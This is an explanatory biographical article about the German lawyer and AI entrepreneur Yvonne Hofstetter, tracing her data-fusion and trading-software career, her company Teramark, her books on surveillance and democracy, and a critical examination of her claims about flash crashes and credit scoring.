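# Yvonne Hofstetter: lawyer, AI entrepreneur and critic of AI in Germany

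## Law studies, the software industry and Teramark Technologies

Yvonne Hofstetter, born in 1966, is a German lawyer, software entrepreneur and author. Since about 1999 she has worked for companies whose programs analyse large amounts of data and recommend decisions, and since 2013 she has warned German readers that such programs endanger freedom and democracy. Unusually, she kept running such companies while she published these warnings.

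### From law to trading software

Hofstetter comes from Frankfurt am Main, attended a convent school and studied law, according to her Pirate Security Conference speaker biography, *Yvonne Hofstetter*. She worked for a while as a hotel manager before entering the technology industry, according to Jens-Christian Rabe's profile in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Eine stille Revolution* (2016). Neither account names a university or mentions any work as a practising lawyer.

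A dated CV from an Austrian conference, European Forum Alpbach's *Yvonne Hofstetter*, is the most precise record of the next ten years. It starts in 1999, when Hofstetter was business relationship manager at iXEC Executive Management Systems in Germany. In 2001 she moved to EXE Technologies, a US software company, as a product manager, a role that usually involves working out with customers and engineers what a program should do. EXE used artificial intelligence to optimise the supply chains of international companies, according to *Yvonne Hofstetter* by Comma Press, the British publisher of one of her texts.

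The Geneva foundation GESDA describes her early work more specifically in *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2024), which says she began as a product manager for "distributed" artificial intelligence, a field that includes multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system is software made of many programs that each pursue a goal and react to one another. In a delivery network, for instance, each lorry might have a program whose goal is to keep it full, and each parcel might have one whose goal is punctual delivery. When a lorry breaks down, the programs for its parcels send requests to the programs for the other lorries, and this exchange produces a new plan. No central program has to recalculate the whole network, which helps when conditions change faster than anyone can redo the full plan.

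EXE went through a merger in 2004 and Hofstetter left. According to Comma Press, she then took over the German branch of an Irish financial technology company that specialised in algorithmic currency trading. The Alpbach CV first lists a year as product manager at the German branch of Altrilog SAS, and then a post from 2005 to 2009 at VH Finance Technologies Limited, where she was vice-president for finance and operations and also handled product management. VH is presumably the Irish company, and the detail about a German branch in Comma Press's account may come from the Altrilog job.

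In algorithmic trading, programs choose the time, price or amount of trades on financial markets. A simple program might help a bank sell 50 million euros by splitting the order into small pieces and spreading them over the day, so that the sale does not push the price down. More advanced programs also determine whether to buy or sell at all. In high-frequency trading, the extreme case, programs exploit tiny price differences for the same share on different exchanges within thousandths of a second. Hofstetter's field was currencies, and the systems she later described from that time either gave a trader the exact amount and price for an order or placed the order themselves.

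Her biographies disagree about when she began this career. Deutsche Telekom's *Yvonne Hofstetter, lawyer and an essayist* dates her specialisation in learning machines to 1998. The conference biography Rise of AI's *Prof. Yvonne Hofstetter* gives 1999 but places her at a US software provider, which does not fit iXEC's place in the Alpbach list. A note in Hofstetter's *Die Macht der Algorithmen* (2015), the printed version of a lecture from November 2014, has her at the US company from 2000. In the discussion after that lecture she spoke of 17 years of experience, which implies a start in 1997. Only the Alpbach CV ties every year to an employer and a post, so 1999 is the safest date for her first software job, and the other versions seem to merge iXEC and EXE. Speakers and authors usually supply such biographies themselves, so where these agree, they probably repeat a single account.

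### Data fusion, from radar aircraft to currency markets

Data fusion connects Hofstetter's work in finance to her later warnings. It combines data from many different kinds of sources into one picture of a situation to support a decision. In the 2014 lecture, Hofstetter argued that "big data", the collection and analysis of very large, mixed datasets, was a marketing name for this older military technique. Her example was the AWACS, a surveillance aircraft with a large radar dish on its back, and she divided its work into three steps.

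The aircraft first collects data with radar, which sends out radiation and picks up what other aircraft reflect, and with passive sensors, which only receive signals, such as radio transmissions from nearby planes. It also receives civil flight plans, some on paper, and reports from intelligence officers. Engineers call such sources non-commensurable, meaning they have no common measure. A radar echo gives a position and a speed, for example, while a flight plan gives a route and an operator.

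The next step is to assess the situation. *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion For Governments*, a page on the website of Teramark Technologies, the company that Hofstetter later ran, describes this step in more technical detail. Software cleans up the raw data from each sensor separately and passes them to a "fusion engine", which combines the data and detects and classifies objects that do not belong in the environment. Suppose an aircraft appears on radar, its position matches no flight plan, and it does not answer on the radio. Together these facts strongly suggest an intruder, though none of them would be enough alone.

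Hofstetter called the last step the control strategy, in which a machine works out what to do and may also do it. She asked the audience to imagine that the system had identified a Russian Sukhoi over Latvia. Someone must then decide whether to shoot it down or let it pass, without knowing the pilot's intentions, and she said machines are very good at decisions under uncertainty. In her view, industry had already solved collection and was working hard on assessment, at that time mostly of consumers, but the real danger lay in the control strategy.

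The AWACS example supports the first two steps much better than the third. Hofstetter herself mentioned that the aircraft carries human operators, and she gave no case in which its computers had determined whether to fire. She offered only a hypothetical example and a general claim about machines. Trading is the better example because trading programs do compute an action and carry it out.

Hofstetter traces the spread of data fusion from the military to finance back to the end of the Cold War. The defence industry reorganised after 1989, and around 2000 the German government under Gerhard Schröder wanted to combine Europe's arms makers into one group. The result was the aerospace group EADS, which absorbed many smaller defence companies. Hofstetter said that many of the physicists and other scientists who had worked on data fusion did not join EADS, but looked for an industry as combative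 as the military and built the same kind of system for the stock exchange.

The story is plausible because the mathematics carries over well. A trader also has to combine different kinds of signals (prices, interest rates, news) and act on incomplete information. But the account is Hofstetter's alone and includes no names or numbers. According to the Alpbach CV, she was at iXEC and EXE in those years, outside both defence and finance. She may have heard the story from colleagues who made the move.

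### Teramark Technologies

Comma Press reports that Teramark Technologies GmbH came out of a management buyout in 2008–09, during the financial crisis, in which managers bought all or part of the business from its owners. The company had its offices in a converted farmstead in Zolling, a village near Freising, north of Munich. On its website, under *Our Mission*, the company wrote that a core team that had worked together for years founded it in 2009 so that they could choose their projects without outside pressure. The two accounts differ slightly in emphasis but are compatible if the team left the trading company and took its software with them. The seller and the price remain unclear.

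The company's website lists two founders, Hofstetter and Christian Brandlhuber. Hofstetter was managing director and, in the company's words, the "link" between customers and the technology department. Brandlhuber headed technology and designed the algorithms. Teramark Technologies described the rest of its staff as mathematicians, quantitative analysts, data scientists and software engineers, all working in Germany. It said that its sales teams were placed in other companies and that an advisory board provided outside expertise. Hofstetter therefore knew the systems as a manager who specified and sold them, while others did the programming.

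Teramark listed multi-agent systems and nearly every branch of machine learning among its methods. Machine learning programs improve at a task from data instead of following rules written by hand. The company sold these methods under two brands, RisqLabs for risk and SuppliLabs for logistics.

RisqLabs continued the work from the trading years. The website mentions little beyond data fusion, forecasting and a need for supercomputers, but GESDA describes Teramark's business as "situational awareness" for risks in financial markets. The founders came from the field of currency risk.

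Take a European company that expects a payment of 10 million dollars in a few months. At today's rate of 1.10 dollars per euro the payment is worth 9.09 million euros. If the euro climbs to 1.20 dollars before the money arrives, it is worth only 8.33 million, and the company has lost about 0.76 million without doing anything wrong. It can protect itself by hedging, that is, by taking a financial position that offsets the possible loss. The usual instrument is a forward contract, in which the company agrees today to sell dollars on a later date at a fixed rate. Assume for simplicity that this rate is also 1.10. If the company sells a share $h$ of the payment forward and exchanges the rest at the later market rate $S$, it ends up, in millions of euros, with

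$$V = 10\left(\frac{h}{1.10} + \frac{1-h}{S}\right).$$

If 60% is sold forward and the rate is later 1.20, the contract brings in 5.45 million and the market sale 3.33 million, for a total of 8.79 million. This reduces the loss from about 0.76 million to 0.30 million.

| Dollars per euro when the payment arrives | Nothing sold forward | 60% sold forward | All sold forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.45 | 9.09 |
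| 1.10 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| 1.20 | 8.33 | 8.79 | 9.09 |

*Value of the payment in millions of euros.*

Selling everything forward has drawbacks. If the dollar strengthens, the fully hedged company misses a gain of 0.91 million, as the top row shows. The payment itself may also be uncertain. If the customer cancels half the order, only 5 million dollars arrive, but a company that has sold 60% forward still owes 6 million under its contract and must buy the missing million at the market rate at that time. Contracts also cost money, particularly if the company keeps changing them.

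The software chooses the percentage $h$ and adjusts it as the situation changes. In Hofstetter's terms, exchange rates and expected payments are the collected data, an estimate of where the dollar may go is the assessment, and $h$ is the control strategy. The program can recommend the new percentage to a treasurer or trade on it directly. The Risk.net article *Banks, vendors mine AI for corporate FX hedging* reports that many companies still do this by hand, and that learning programs can help to adjust the percentage but are only as good as their data. The benefit depends on the quality of the forecast, and an adjustable hedge with poor forecasts can easily do worse than a fixed 60%, after costs. Teramark's own descriptions of RisqLabs include no results that would allow this comparison.

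The company returned to supply chains, Hofstetter's field at EXE, with SuppliLabs. Teramark Technologies' *The Need* notes that each haulier has already optimised its own deliveries, but online shopping still sends half-empty lorries into the same streets. Teramark proposed to pool these deliveries. Shippers, hauliers and the city would form a community, with the city contributing parking space. A trustee would run software in which members advertise their shipments and free capacity. The software would assign all goods for one district, whether for shops or private customers, to a single haulier, so that ideally one lorry would serve a whole street. It would also work out the loads and routes, and a multi-agent system would handle delays and breakdowns as they occurred.

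It is hard to dispute that fewer half-empty lorries would mean less traffic and lower costs. But getting competitors to share their customers and capacity with a common trustee is difficult, and no routing algorithm can solve that problem. Teramark's description reads as a proposal and includes no city, pilot project or measured saving. The product does match Hofstetter's public recommendations. In the 2014 discussion, she named ports, lorries and urban deliveries as areas where German companies could earn money from big data without watching people.

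### State customers, defence and the end of the company

It is much harder to establish what Teramark did for governments. The note printed with Hofstetter's lecture describes a "globally leading" company that develops artificial intelligence for state institutions and business, and she told Rabe in 2016 that she analysed data for state customers and industry. Neither account names a customer. In the lecture, she complained that demand for Teramark's work came only from abroad. If that was accurate, the state customers of 2014 were foreign, or their orders were too small to count. The one public-sector project she described in any detail, a system for the Bavarian police, dates from about 1999, ten years before Teramark existed.

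The evidence for defence work is thinner still. According to the Pirate Security Conference biography, Hofstetter has worked since 1999 for software companies that build multi-agent systems for the arms industry and for automated trading. The trading work is easy to find in the Alpbach CV, but none of the employers listed there is recognisably an arms supplier, although EXE or iXEC may have had military customers. Teramark's page for governments uses fighter aircraft and mines as examples of what data fusion can detect, but mentions no military contract. The most concrete statement is Teramark's own, that Brandlhuber "still maintains his involvement in projects for the defence industry". That points to real experience in the founding team, but it does not make Teramark a defence company. The well-documented military work belongs to 21strategies, which Hofstetter has led since 2020.

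Teramark declared that it would not apply data fusion to people, a limit that few software companies of the time advertised. Its reason was that a machine's complete picture of a person, sold on to banks or insurers, violates human dignity. Teramark added that the technique still improves safety when governments use it under strict laws that protect civil rights. The wording leaves unclear whether a state may then fuse data about individuals. The police system had done so to trace links between suspects, so the rule marked either a change of mind or a distinction between state and private use. Hofstetter's lecture supports the second reading, because she said that public authorities had so far taken data protection fairly seriously and that the problem began when private companies used the same technique.

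The company also offered advice to members of parliament, with the stated aim of "professionalizing" German parliaments and governments in digital matters. By then Hofstetter, its managing director, was a public figure, and the company's consulting and her publishing probably helped each other.

Teramark called itself profitable, self-funded and free of long-term loans, but gave no turnover or staff numbers with those claims. According to Comma Press, Hofstetter managed the company until 2019, whereas The Org's *Yvonne Hofstetter*, a profile on a website that compiles company staff lists, gives 2018 as the end of her post. The publisher's text is the better source, though both dates could be right if she gave up daily management before her formal position. An undated version of the contact details in Teramark Technologies' *Our Mission* adds "i. L." to the company's name. This stands for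 "in Liquidation", the stage in which a German company has dissolved and its liquidators pay its debts and distribute what is left. Owners can also close a solvent company this way, so liquidation does not by itself mean insolvency.

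## Becoming a public critic in German media, 2013 to 2019

Few people outside the software trade knew Hofstetter's name until the summer of 2013. Her public career began with an essay for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a leading German daily, titled *Ein totalitäres System* (2013), "A Totalitarian System". The paper published it online on Saturday 8 June and credited it to its Sunday edition. A note under the text introduced her as managing director of Teramark, which was her main credential. She wrote that readers would be horrified if they knew what technologists like her could do with their data.

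### Optimisers on the trading floor and in the lorry

The essay is about software agents, the programs that make up a multi-agent system. Hofstetter compared an agent to a pet, because its trainer rewards it for reaching its goal and punishes it for missing. In her example from currency trading, an agent sells 5.3 million euros for dollars and buys 2.67 million pounds, and it recalculates every minute, day and night, five days a week. The human trader stays on as an "algo babysitter".

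Hofstetter then reported that French cities were to get logistics centres on their outskirts, and that every delivery lorry would carry a tablet computer running a software agent. When a parcel needs a lorry, the agents bid for it based on each lorry's distance, costs, traffic and current load. The cheapest bid wins, and the driver follows the new route. Hofstetter concluded that the driver had become part of the machine. The scheme she was warning about is very close to the delivery software that her own company, Teramark, proposed.

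Her argument about society starts from the agents' objective function, the quantity a program tries to maximise. In her examples this is always the owner's advantage. To increase it, companies need data about everyone, and people who refuse to supply it lose out. Someone without a Facebook profile, she wrote, has worse chances of getting a job. Those who do take part must compete on the system's terms and always be the fastest or the most beautiful, so the software's aim becomes their own. She called the result totalitarian because it reaches into all social relationships, and added that nobody can switch off a network without a centre.

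The passages about finance are the strongest and draw on her own work. She explained that banks test trading programs less carefully than engineers test air traffic control because, by the time the tests are finished, the price pattern the program was meant to exploit may have disappeared. In her account, many fund managers check little more than past profits, which are almost no help in predicting when a program will fail.

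Hofstetter's argument is much weaker when it moves from the exchange to society. Some trading programs deliberately deceive other traders, but she wrote only that one can well imagine similar methods spreading to daily life. An optimiser maximises whatever its owner specifies, which need not be selfish. The lorry auction, which shares out parcels so that fewer lorries are needed, looks more like cooperation than greed. "Totalitarian" is also a strange word for a system that by her own description has no centre, since people normally use it for states with a single ruling power.

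Although Hofstetter is a lawyer, none of the remedies in her essay is a law. She told readers to hold back their data and to resist anyone who records or trades in it, even registration offices and tax authorities, which German residents are legally required to deal with. She also hoped that voluntary renunciation might eventually defeat a selfish system, and that schools would educate "heart and conscience" instead of only training workers for the market.

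### Prism and Frank Schirrmacher

On 6 June newspapers in Britain and the United States revealed Prism, a programme through which American intelligence obtained data from internet companies. Hofstetter's essay appeared in the Sunday paper on 9 June, the day their source, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, made his identity public. She mentioned Prism in a single sentence, as dramatic proof that states also use such technology, and the rest of the essay would work without it. She or an editor probably added the sentence late. The FAZ put links to its own Prism coverage next to her text, so an argument based mostly on trading and logistics became part of the largest surveillance story in years.

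She also had a powerful supporter in Frank Schirrmacher, one of the five publishers of the FAZ and, in Rabe's view, probably the best-known critic of digitalisation in Germany. In his book *Ego*, published a few months before her essay, Schirrmacher had argued that an economic model of the selfish human being had passed from Cold War strategists to trading programs and from there into everyday life. Hofstetter had worked on such programs and offered first-hand testimony for much the same thesis. Schirrmacher called her one of the "key figures" in the debate about society's future. He died in June 2014, before her first book came out, so he can only have based that judgement on her early articles and on personal acquaintance. It is unclear whether he commissioned the 2013 essay, which ran in the politics section, while he oversaw the culture pages.

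### *Sie wissen alles* and the turn to law

Hofstetter's first book, *Sie wissen alles* ("They Know Everything"), followed in autumn 2014. In the subtitle, she promised to explain how intelligent machines enter our lives and why we must fight for our freedom. Comma Press calls it a bestseller. Deutsche Welle's profile from that December, *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2014), reports her call for new laws to protect privacy and regulate algorithms. It also gives her occupation as "self-declared artificial intelligence evangelist", which suggests she did not oppose the technology.

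Hofstetter summarized her case in *Digitale Revolution, gesellschaftlicher Umbruch*, a guest column for the Protestant academy in Tutzing that she updated in 2017. She wrote that military data fusion used to deal with objects such as aircraft. Since the arrival of the iPhone, however, most of the available data have come from people, and companies now apply the same technique to them. She drew on Immanuel Kant's distinction between a person, who is a subject with rights and duties, and a thing, which is an object that others may use. Hofstetter argued that a business that regards people as deposits of raw material treats them as objects and so violates the first article of Germany's constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable.

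Hofstetter therefore demanded a right to "digital abstinence", so that nobody suffers a disadvantage for staying offline. She also wanted companies to have to disclose what they plan to do with personal data, where and for how long they store them, what conclusions they draw, and to whom they sell them. The duty to disclose conclusions goes furthest, because customers don't know when a retailer has inferred from their purchases that they are pregnant or short of money. Hofstetter acknowledged that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, would secure part of this.

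The column also shows that she could be careless with facts. She claimed, without giving a source, that Americans without a Facebook profile or something similar pay 15% more for health insurance. This cannot be true in general, because since 2014 federal law has allowed insurers to vary the price of individual policies only by age, place, family size and tobacco use. She also described "data fusion" as another term for "algorithm", although an algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for a computation. Her argument about dignity does not depend on either claim. But her authority came from technical knowledge, so such errors hurt her credibility more than they would hurt a philosopher's.

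### Dignity against free trade

In March 2015 the Federal Agency for Civic Education, a public body that supplies schools and citizens with political information, devoted an issue of its journal to big data. *Big Data* (2015), by Morozov, Stöcker and colleagues, includes Hofstetter's essay on market power, *Verkannte Revolution* ("Misjudged Revolution"). She argued that citizens in a democracy can elect and control those who govern them, but that power was now moving to internet companies that own both the data and the technology to analyse them, reveal little about their work and aim for monopolies.

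She explained the conflict through two legal traditions, citing an article by the American legal scholar James Q. Whitman. In this account, European law derives privacy from dignity, which includes control over one's name, image and reputation, while American law starts from liberty, understood as freedom from regulation. Her example was the hack of Sony Pictures in late 2014, in which the hackers gave journalists staff emails, salaries and details of employees' illnesses. When Sony took legal steps to prevent publication, most American commentators replied that free speech protected the publishers. Hofstetter considered this unthinkable in Europe. That is too strong, because German courts also weigh press freedom against privacy and sometimes allow the publication of illegally obtained material, but she is right that German courts start from a different principle.

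Her main legal authority was a 1969 decision by Germany's Constitutional Court, which declared it incompatible with human dignity to register and catalogue a person's whole personality. She wrote that big data does exactly this and more. The quotation is apt, but the case helps her less than it seems to, because the judges were reviewing an official household survey and let it stand. Constitutional rights in Germany also bind the state directly, but affect private companies mainly through ordinary laws and the courts that interpret them. Since Hofstetter saw the danger chiefly in companies, dignity alone could not settle the matter, and parliaments would have to write the rules.

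In the essay, Hofstetter also replied to people who found her too gloomy. She complained that those who warn are quickly labelled cultural pessimists, although every good engineer analyses what could go wrong with a system. She ended with a developer who left an American software firm in protest at its profit-first rules and later succeeded with data analysis for factories. The anecdote was meant to show that artificial intelligence can earn money without monitoring people.

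Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, posed a more serious challenge in the essay that opens the same issue, though he was not answering her. He also rejected the business model of Google and Facebook. But he argued that people give up control over their lives just as surely by refusing modern technology, since so much knowledge and culture now depends on it. He thought the real question was who owns the data and the services. This is a strong objection to what Hofstetter had told readers in 2013, and in her next book she moved some way towards his position.

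### Nine authors and a manifesto

Later in 2015 Hofstetter signed the "Digital Manifesto", a joint appeal in Spektrum der Wissenschaft, the German sister magazine of Scientific American. In the first part, *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, Helbing, Frey and colleagues warned that algorithms could automate society and steer citizens remotely. The second, *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter*, discussed remedies. Scientific American published the English version, *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, on 25 February 2017.

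The authors' central worry was "big nudging". A nudge influences people's choices through the way options are presented, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The canteen presents the fruit in the same way to everyone, but with enough personal data, a government or company could find out which presentation works on each person and use it without anyone noticing. Banks already calculate a score for a person from data about them, and the authors also rejected extending this practice to whole populations through "citizen scores". They did not reject the technology itself and expected it to bring gains in health care and city planning. But they feared an automated society "with totalitarian features", a phrase close to Hofstetter's 2013 title.

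Their ten demands include decentralised information systems, filters that users control themselves, more transparency and better digital education. They also call for support for informational self-determination, the right to decide how one's personal data is used, which the German Constitutional Court recognised in 1983. These are principles, and most specify neither a responsible body nor a penalty.

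It is impossible to tell how much of the manifesto Hofstetter wrote. Dirk Helbing, a professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich, is listed first. The other eight follow in alphabetical order, so her sixth place doesn't indicate her share: the economist Bruno S. Frey, the decision researcher Gerd Gigerenzer, Ernst Hafen, Michael Hagner, Hofstetter, Jeroen van den Hoven, Roberto V. Zicari and Andrej Zwitter. The themes match her own work, but Helbing and others had also written about them, and it would be wrong to treat the manifesto as hers. It did lead to her being grouped with scientists. FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), a journal for politically engaged computing professionals, summarised the appeal and counted her among "nine renowned scientists", although she held no academic post and Scientific American correctly introduced her as a lawyer, AI expert and company manager.

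### *Das Ende der Demokratie*

The second book, *Das Ende der Demokratie* (2016), "The End of Democracy", is dedicated to the European Parliament and is largely written as a novel. Two scientists train a learning machine, Ai, to be a politician, to find out whether such a machine is compatible with democracy. They discuss how many variables a democracy has and how opinions spread through a network, and then run simulations. In one group of simulations, set in 2018, France leaves the eurozone and makes its border controls permanent. In another, set in 2025, productivity is high but there are fewer jobs. The last part of the book moves from the scientists' experiments to law and reform.

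In the preface, Hofstetter asked what happens to free societies when people who hold power over others get direct access to networked AI. She considered this more pressing than the popular question of whether AI might one day become independent and end humanity, which she set aside. This is a sober and defensible starting point. But the prologue, only a few pages later, is set in 2101 and tells of a machine that disposed of its makers and then its followers because it no longer distinguished between real and simulated people. Readers could understandably conclude that she was predicting a robot takeover.

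Rabe, who met her at the Frankfurt Book Fair for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, picked out three proposals:

- **A wider right to sue over machine decisions.** Someone who is refused a loan because of a score could then have a court examine the calculation. European law was already moving this way. The data protection regulation, adopted a few months before the book appeared, lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and demand that a human being look at the case.
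- **An end to the economy of free services.** Users of a search engine or social network pay with data at present. If they paid with money, the provider would have less reason to watch them. It might still do so, however, and earn twice, and people with little money would be the first to lose access.
- **A second, public internet in Europe.** Europeans would no longer depend on the infrastructure of American companies, which Hofstetter wanted to replace with systems that protect fundamental rights by design. The cost would be enormous, and users would have to leave the networks where their friends already are. A public network could also make state surveillance easier, which is an awkward possibility for an author who had cited Prism as a warning.

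With these proposals, Hofstetter wanted courts and public infrastructure to achieve what she had sought through individual restraint in 2013. She still exercised restraint herself, telling Rabe that she used an old mobile phone only for calls and text messages, stayed off Facebook and connected no household appliances to the internet.

Rabe called it a very good book that puts the reader in a very bad mood. He described the writing as sober and precise, and found Hofstetter far too calm to be an alarmist. His one mild reservation was that her trust in European politics seemed almost touching. He also reported that the publisher, C. Bertelsmann, had suggested the lurid title, and that Hofstetter did not want to be seen as an enemy of technology, since she analysed data for a living. This answers the charge of hostility to technology fairly well, but the charge of alarmism less well, because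 she wrote the prologue herself and had already used the word "totalitarian" in her first newspaper essay.

### From citizens to states

In her third book, *Der unsichtbare Krieg* ("The Invisible War", 2019), Hofstetter turned to conflict between states. She argued that digital espionage, sabotage and propaganda have become an affordable substitute for war. Governments can deny involvement when private hackers carry out the attacks, which lowers the risk of retaliation. Poorer states can also afford such attacks, so more states take part and the international order becomes less stable. In the chapter on propaganda, she returns to her earlier criticism of internet companies, arguing that the business models of Facebook and Twitter enabled Russia to interfere in the 2016 American election.

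As a lawyer, she was careful with the word "cyberwar". War in the strict legal sense requires action between states, so an attack by criminals does not count, however much damage it does. It is also risky to "hack back", or attack the attacker's computers in return, because hackers often work through machines they have taken over. A company that strikes back may hit an innocent owner in an allied country and cause a diplomatic crisis.

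Hofstetter doubted that a ban on autonomous weapons, which can find and kill a target without human involvement, would succeed. The German government had promised to work for one, but it counted only weapons whose critical functions are entirely beyond human control. By that definition none existed yet, and the government did not want to regulate something that did not exist. She asked whether electronic countermeasures, which disrupt the sensors and radio links of an attacking system, might offer better protection. Her final chapter considers technologies with which Europe could look after its own security. The critic of surveillance was now asking how democracies could arm themselves, a question she worked on in her own company from 2020.

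The book contains some minor factual errors. Hofstetter wrongly described the NSA, an American intelligence agency, as a homeland security authority. She also wrote that the WannaCry ransomware began to spread only "a few days" after hackers had published the security hole it exploited, when it was about four weeks. The longer interval strengthens her point, because it gave users more time to install the fix that Microsoft had already supplied.

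The Federal Agency for Civic Education issued a special edition of the book in 2020, and the Hungarian publisher Corvina published a translation, *Láthatatlan háború*, the same year. Droemer Knaur released an updated German edition, dated 2025, in December 2024.

### The Theodor Heuss Prize and advisory roles

In 2018 Hofstetter received the 53rd Theodor Heuss Prize, named after the first president of the Federal Republic. According to Comma Press, the award honoured her democratic commitment and her work on artificial intelligence "with guard rails". The phrase covers her work as both an entrepreneur and an author, and it fits her position, as she had always insisted that she wanted to limit the technology and keep using it.

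Her advisory roles connect her with Deutsche Telekom, Stuttgart Media University and Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, but it is unclear how much work they involved or what influence she had. Deutsche Telekom presents her on its website among experts who discuss digital responsibility, but does not name a position she held. It also says that she and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former federal justice minister, sponsored an exhibition in Munich about secrecy and democracy.

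## The 2014 lecture in the Bavarian parliament

On 11 November 2014, shortly after *Sie wissen alles* came out, Hofstetter spoke for about twenty minutes in the Bavarian state parliament in Munich. The parliament hosted the evening with the Academy for Political Education in Tutzing, whose director, Ursula Münch, led the discussion. The other guest was Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had resigned as federal justice minister in 1996 because she opposed the bugging of private homes, and later returned to the post. The organisers printed the whole lecture and excerpts from the discussion, including Hofstetter's replies to objections.

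### A blueprint from the stock exchange

Hofstetter argued that data fusion had first spread commercially from the military to the stock exchanges, and was now reaching consumers through the data from their phones, emails and Facebook pages. Finance, in Hofstetter's view, was a blueprint for what could follow. Much had gone wrong there, and whoever had the better algorithms had an advantage over everyone else. Hofstetter said that high-frequency trading caused markets to fail, but kept spreading because the exchanges earned money from it and lobbied for it.

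The point about business models applies well to consumers, since a social network that makes its money from personal data has just as little reason to stop collecting it. The point about failures is harder to apply, because a flash crash, in which a price plunges and rebounds within moments, happens among traders who react to one another at great speed. A bank that scores a borrower makes a single decision, and often nobody notices if the score is wrong. Hofstetter therefore needed separate evidence for the second wave.

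### What the 18,500 flash crashes were

Discussing the first wave, Hofstetter mentioned the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost 900 points in under five minutes and recovered most of them in the next fifteen. She then said that a team in the United States had found 18,500 flash crashes since 2006, all of them too fast for the human eye to see.

The number comes from *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* by Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), who counted 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011. They searched the prices of individual shares for at least ten consecutive moves in the same direction that added up to more than 0.8% and took less than 1.5 seconds. A share that falls from 100 dollars to 99.19 in ten steps within a second meets these conditions, as does one that rises by as much. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini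 Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 of the events and found that 2,760 were upward and 2,380 downward. If the rest of the list is similar, fewer than 9,000 of the 18,520 events were crashes.

Spread over six years, 18,500 events is about twelve per trading day across the whole American market. They are so common that many market participants no longer track them, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017). Hofstetter quoted a real figure, but her audience could easily have imagined 18,500 crashes like the one in May 2010.

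She explained the events by saying that algorithms "get entangled" or contain errors. Johnson and colleagues had proposed a more exact version of the first idea. In their model, $N$ traders choose among strategies that react to the last $m$ price movements, and there are $2^{m+1}$ different strategies. What matters is the ratio

$$\eta = \frac{2^{m+1}}{N}.$$

If $\eta$ is below 1, there are more traders than strategies, so many traders do the same thing at the same moment and the price jumps. Very fast programs have to be simple and can consider little of the past, so $m$ is small. With 1,000 programs and $m = 3$, for example, there are only 16 strategies, each shared by about 60 programs. With $m = 10$ there are 2,048 strategies, so crowding is rare.

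Golub and colleagues disagreed about the cause and blamed American market rules. An exchange must normally pass an order on if another exchange shows a better price, but a trader can skip this step by using an "intermarket sweep order". The order then uses up one exchange's offers at worse and worse prices while better ones remain elsewhere. Golub and colleagues attributed 68% of the events they studied to such orders. This fits Hofstetter's passing remark that a regulation had set off the race for speed.

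Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single large order, which a person could have placed, moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their data recorded time only to the second, but Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a similar view using much finer data from 2014 and 2021. They think many events occur when the market briefly has too few orders, whoever is trading. Entangled algorithms may still cause some of them, but the later evidence does not favour Hofstetter's explanation. Her claim that machines did 80% of electronic trading in the United States was more accurate. Henrichs and colleagues cite 92% of stock volume for 2019.

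### Police files and keystrokes

Hofstetter's best evidence came from a job for the Bavarian criminal police. She said that about 15 years earlier her team had built them a network analysis program to search for connections between people in the files of many police stations. The police suspected that the drug trade was moving from one Bavarian city to another, but the program showed that it was moving from one ethnic group to another.

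The discussion soon turned to deletion. Suppose the files show that A and B were in Stadelheim, a Munich prison, at the same time, and the program concludes that B may be directing drug deals. Some years later the conviction lapses and the authorities must remove it from the federal register. The participants decided that the conclusion about B must then be deleted too.

This is difficult because the system has to store which records each conclusion came from and which further conclusions depend on it. Some conclusions have several sources. If a telephone record also links A and B, the suspicion may survive without the prison record, but it becomes weaker, and the program has to recalculate it. According to Hofstetter, the deletion system ended up larger and more expensive than the analysis itself.

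Hofstetter is the only source for the story, and she gave no figures. But it is a good argument for regulation, because a company that finds deleting data more expensive than analysing it will not delete it voluntarily. She said that banks were now running the same kind of analysis on Facebook data, and that nobody there talked about deletion. The story is much weaker support for her wider view that public authorities had so far respected data protection, because it was only one project, and Prism had come to light just the year before.

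Hofstetter's main example for the consumer wave was credit scoring. She said that lenders use every piece of data, down to the keystroke, and that someone who often presses the delete key in an online form may be poorly educated and will probably struggle to get a loan in future. Later in the lecture, she said without qualification that keystrokes already decide who gets credit or health insurance.

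Some lenders did look at how people type. In 2013 the journalist Andre Meister, in *Willst du einen Kredit?*, quoted a CNN report on Kreditech, a Hamburg company that evaluated up to 8,000 pieces of data and marked applicants down if they wrote entirely in capitals or without any. Best Practice AI's *Financial Services* also mentions that the company looked at keystrokes and whether applicants typed or pasted their names. The Barcelona lender ID Finance records typing speed and typos, though mainly to detect fraud, according to FinTech Futures' *ID Finance brings behavioural biometrics to fraud fight*. None of these accounts mentions the delete key or education.

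Kreditech was also not lending to the people in the audience. In an interview in Lapinsch's *Kreditech* (2014), a manager said the company was not focusing on Germany, where an established credit bureau already scored borrowers. PYMNTS's *Consumer Finance Startup Kreditech Breached* lists nine countries where the company made loans, not including Germany.

Her general point has held up much better than her example. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop and found that the traces customers leave just by visiting or registering on a website predict unpaid bills as well as a credit bureau's score does.

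### Traders who would not go back

In the discussion, Kerstin Celina, a member of the state parliament, doubted that young people would ever demand better protection of their data. Hofstetter replied with another story from her working life. She said that even traders who knew their market very well never wanted to work without a trading program again once they had tried one. This frightened her, and she expected young adults, who face too many choices, to be just as receptive to such guidance.

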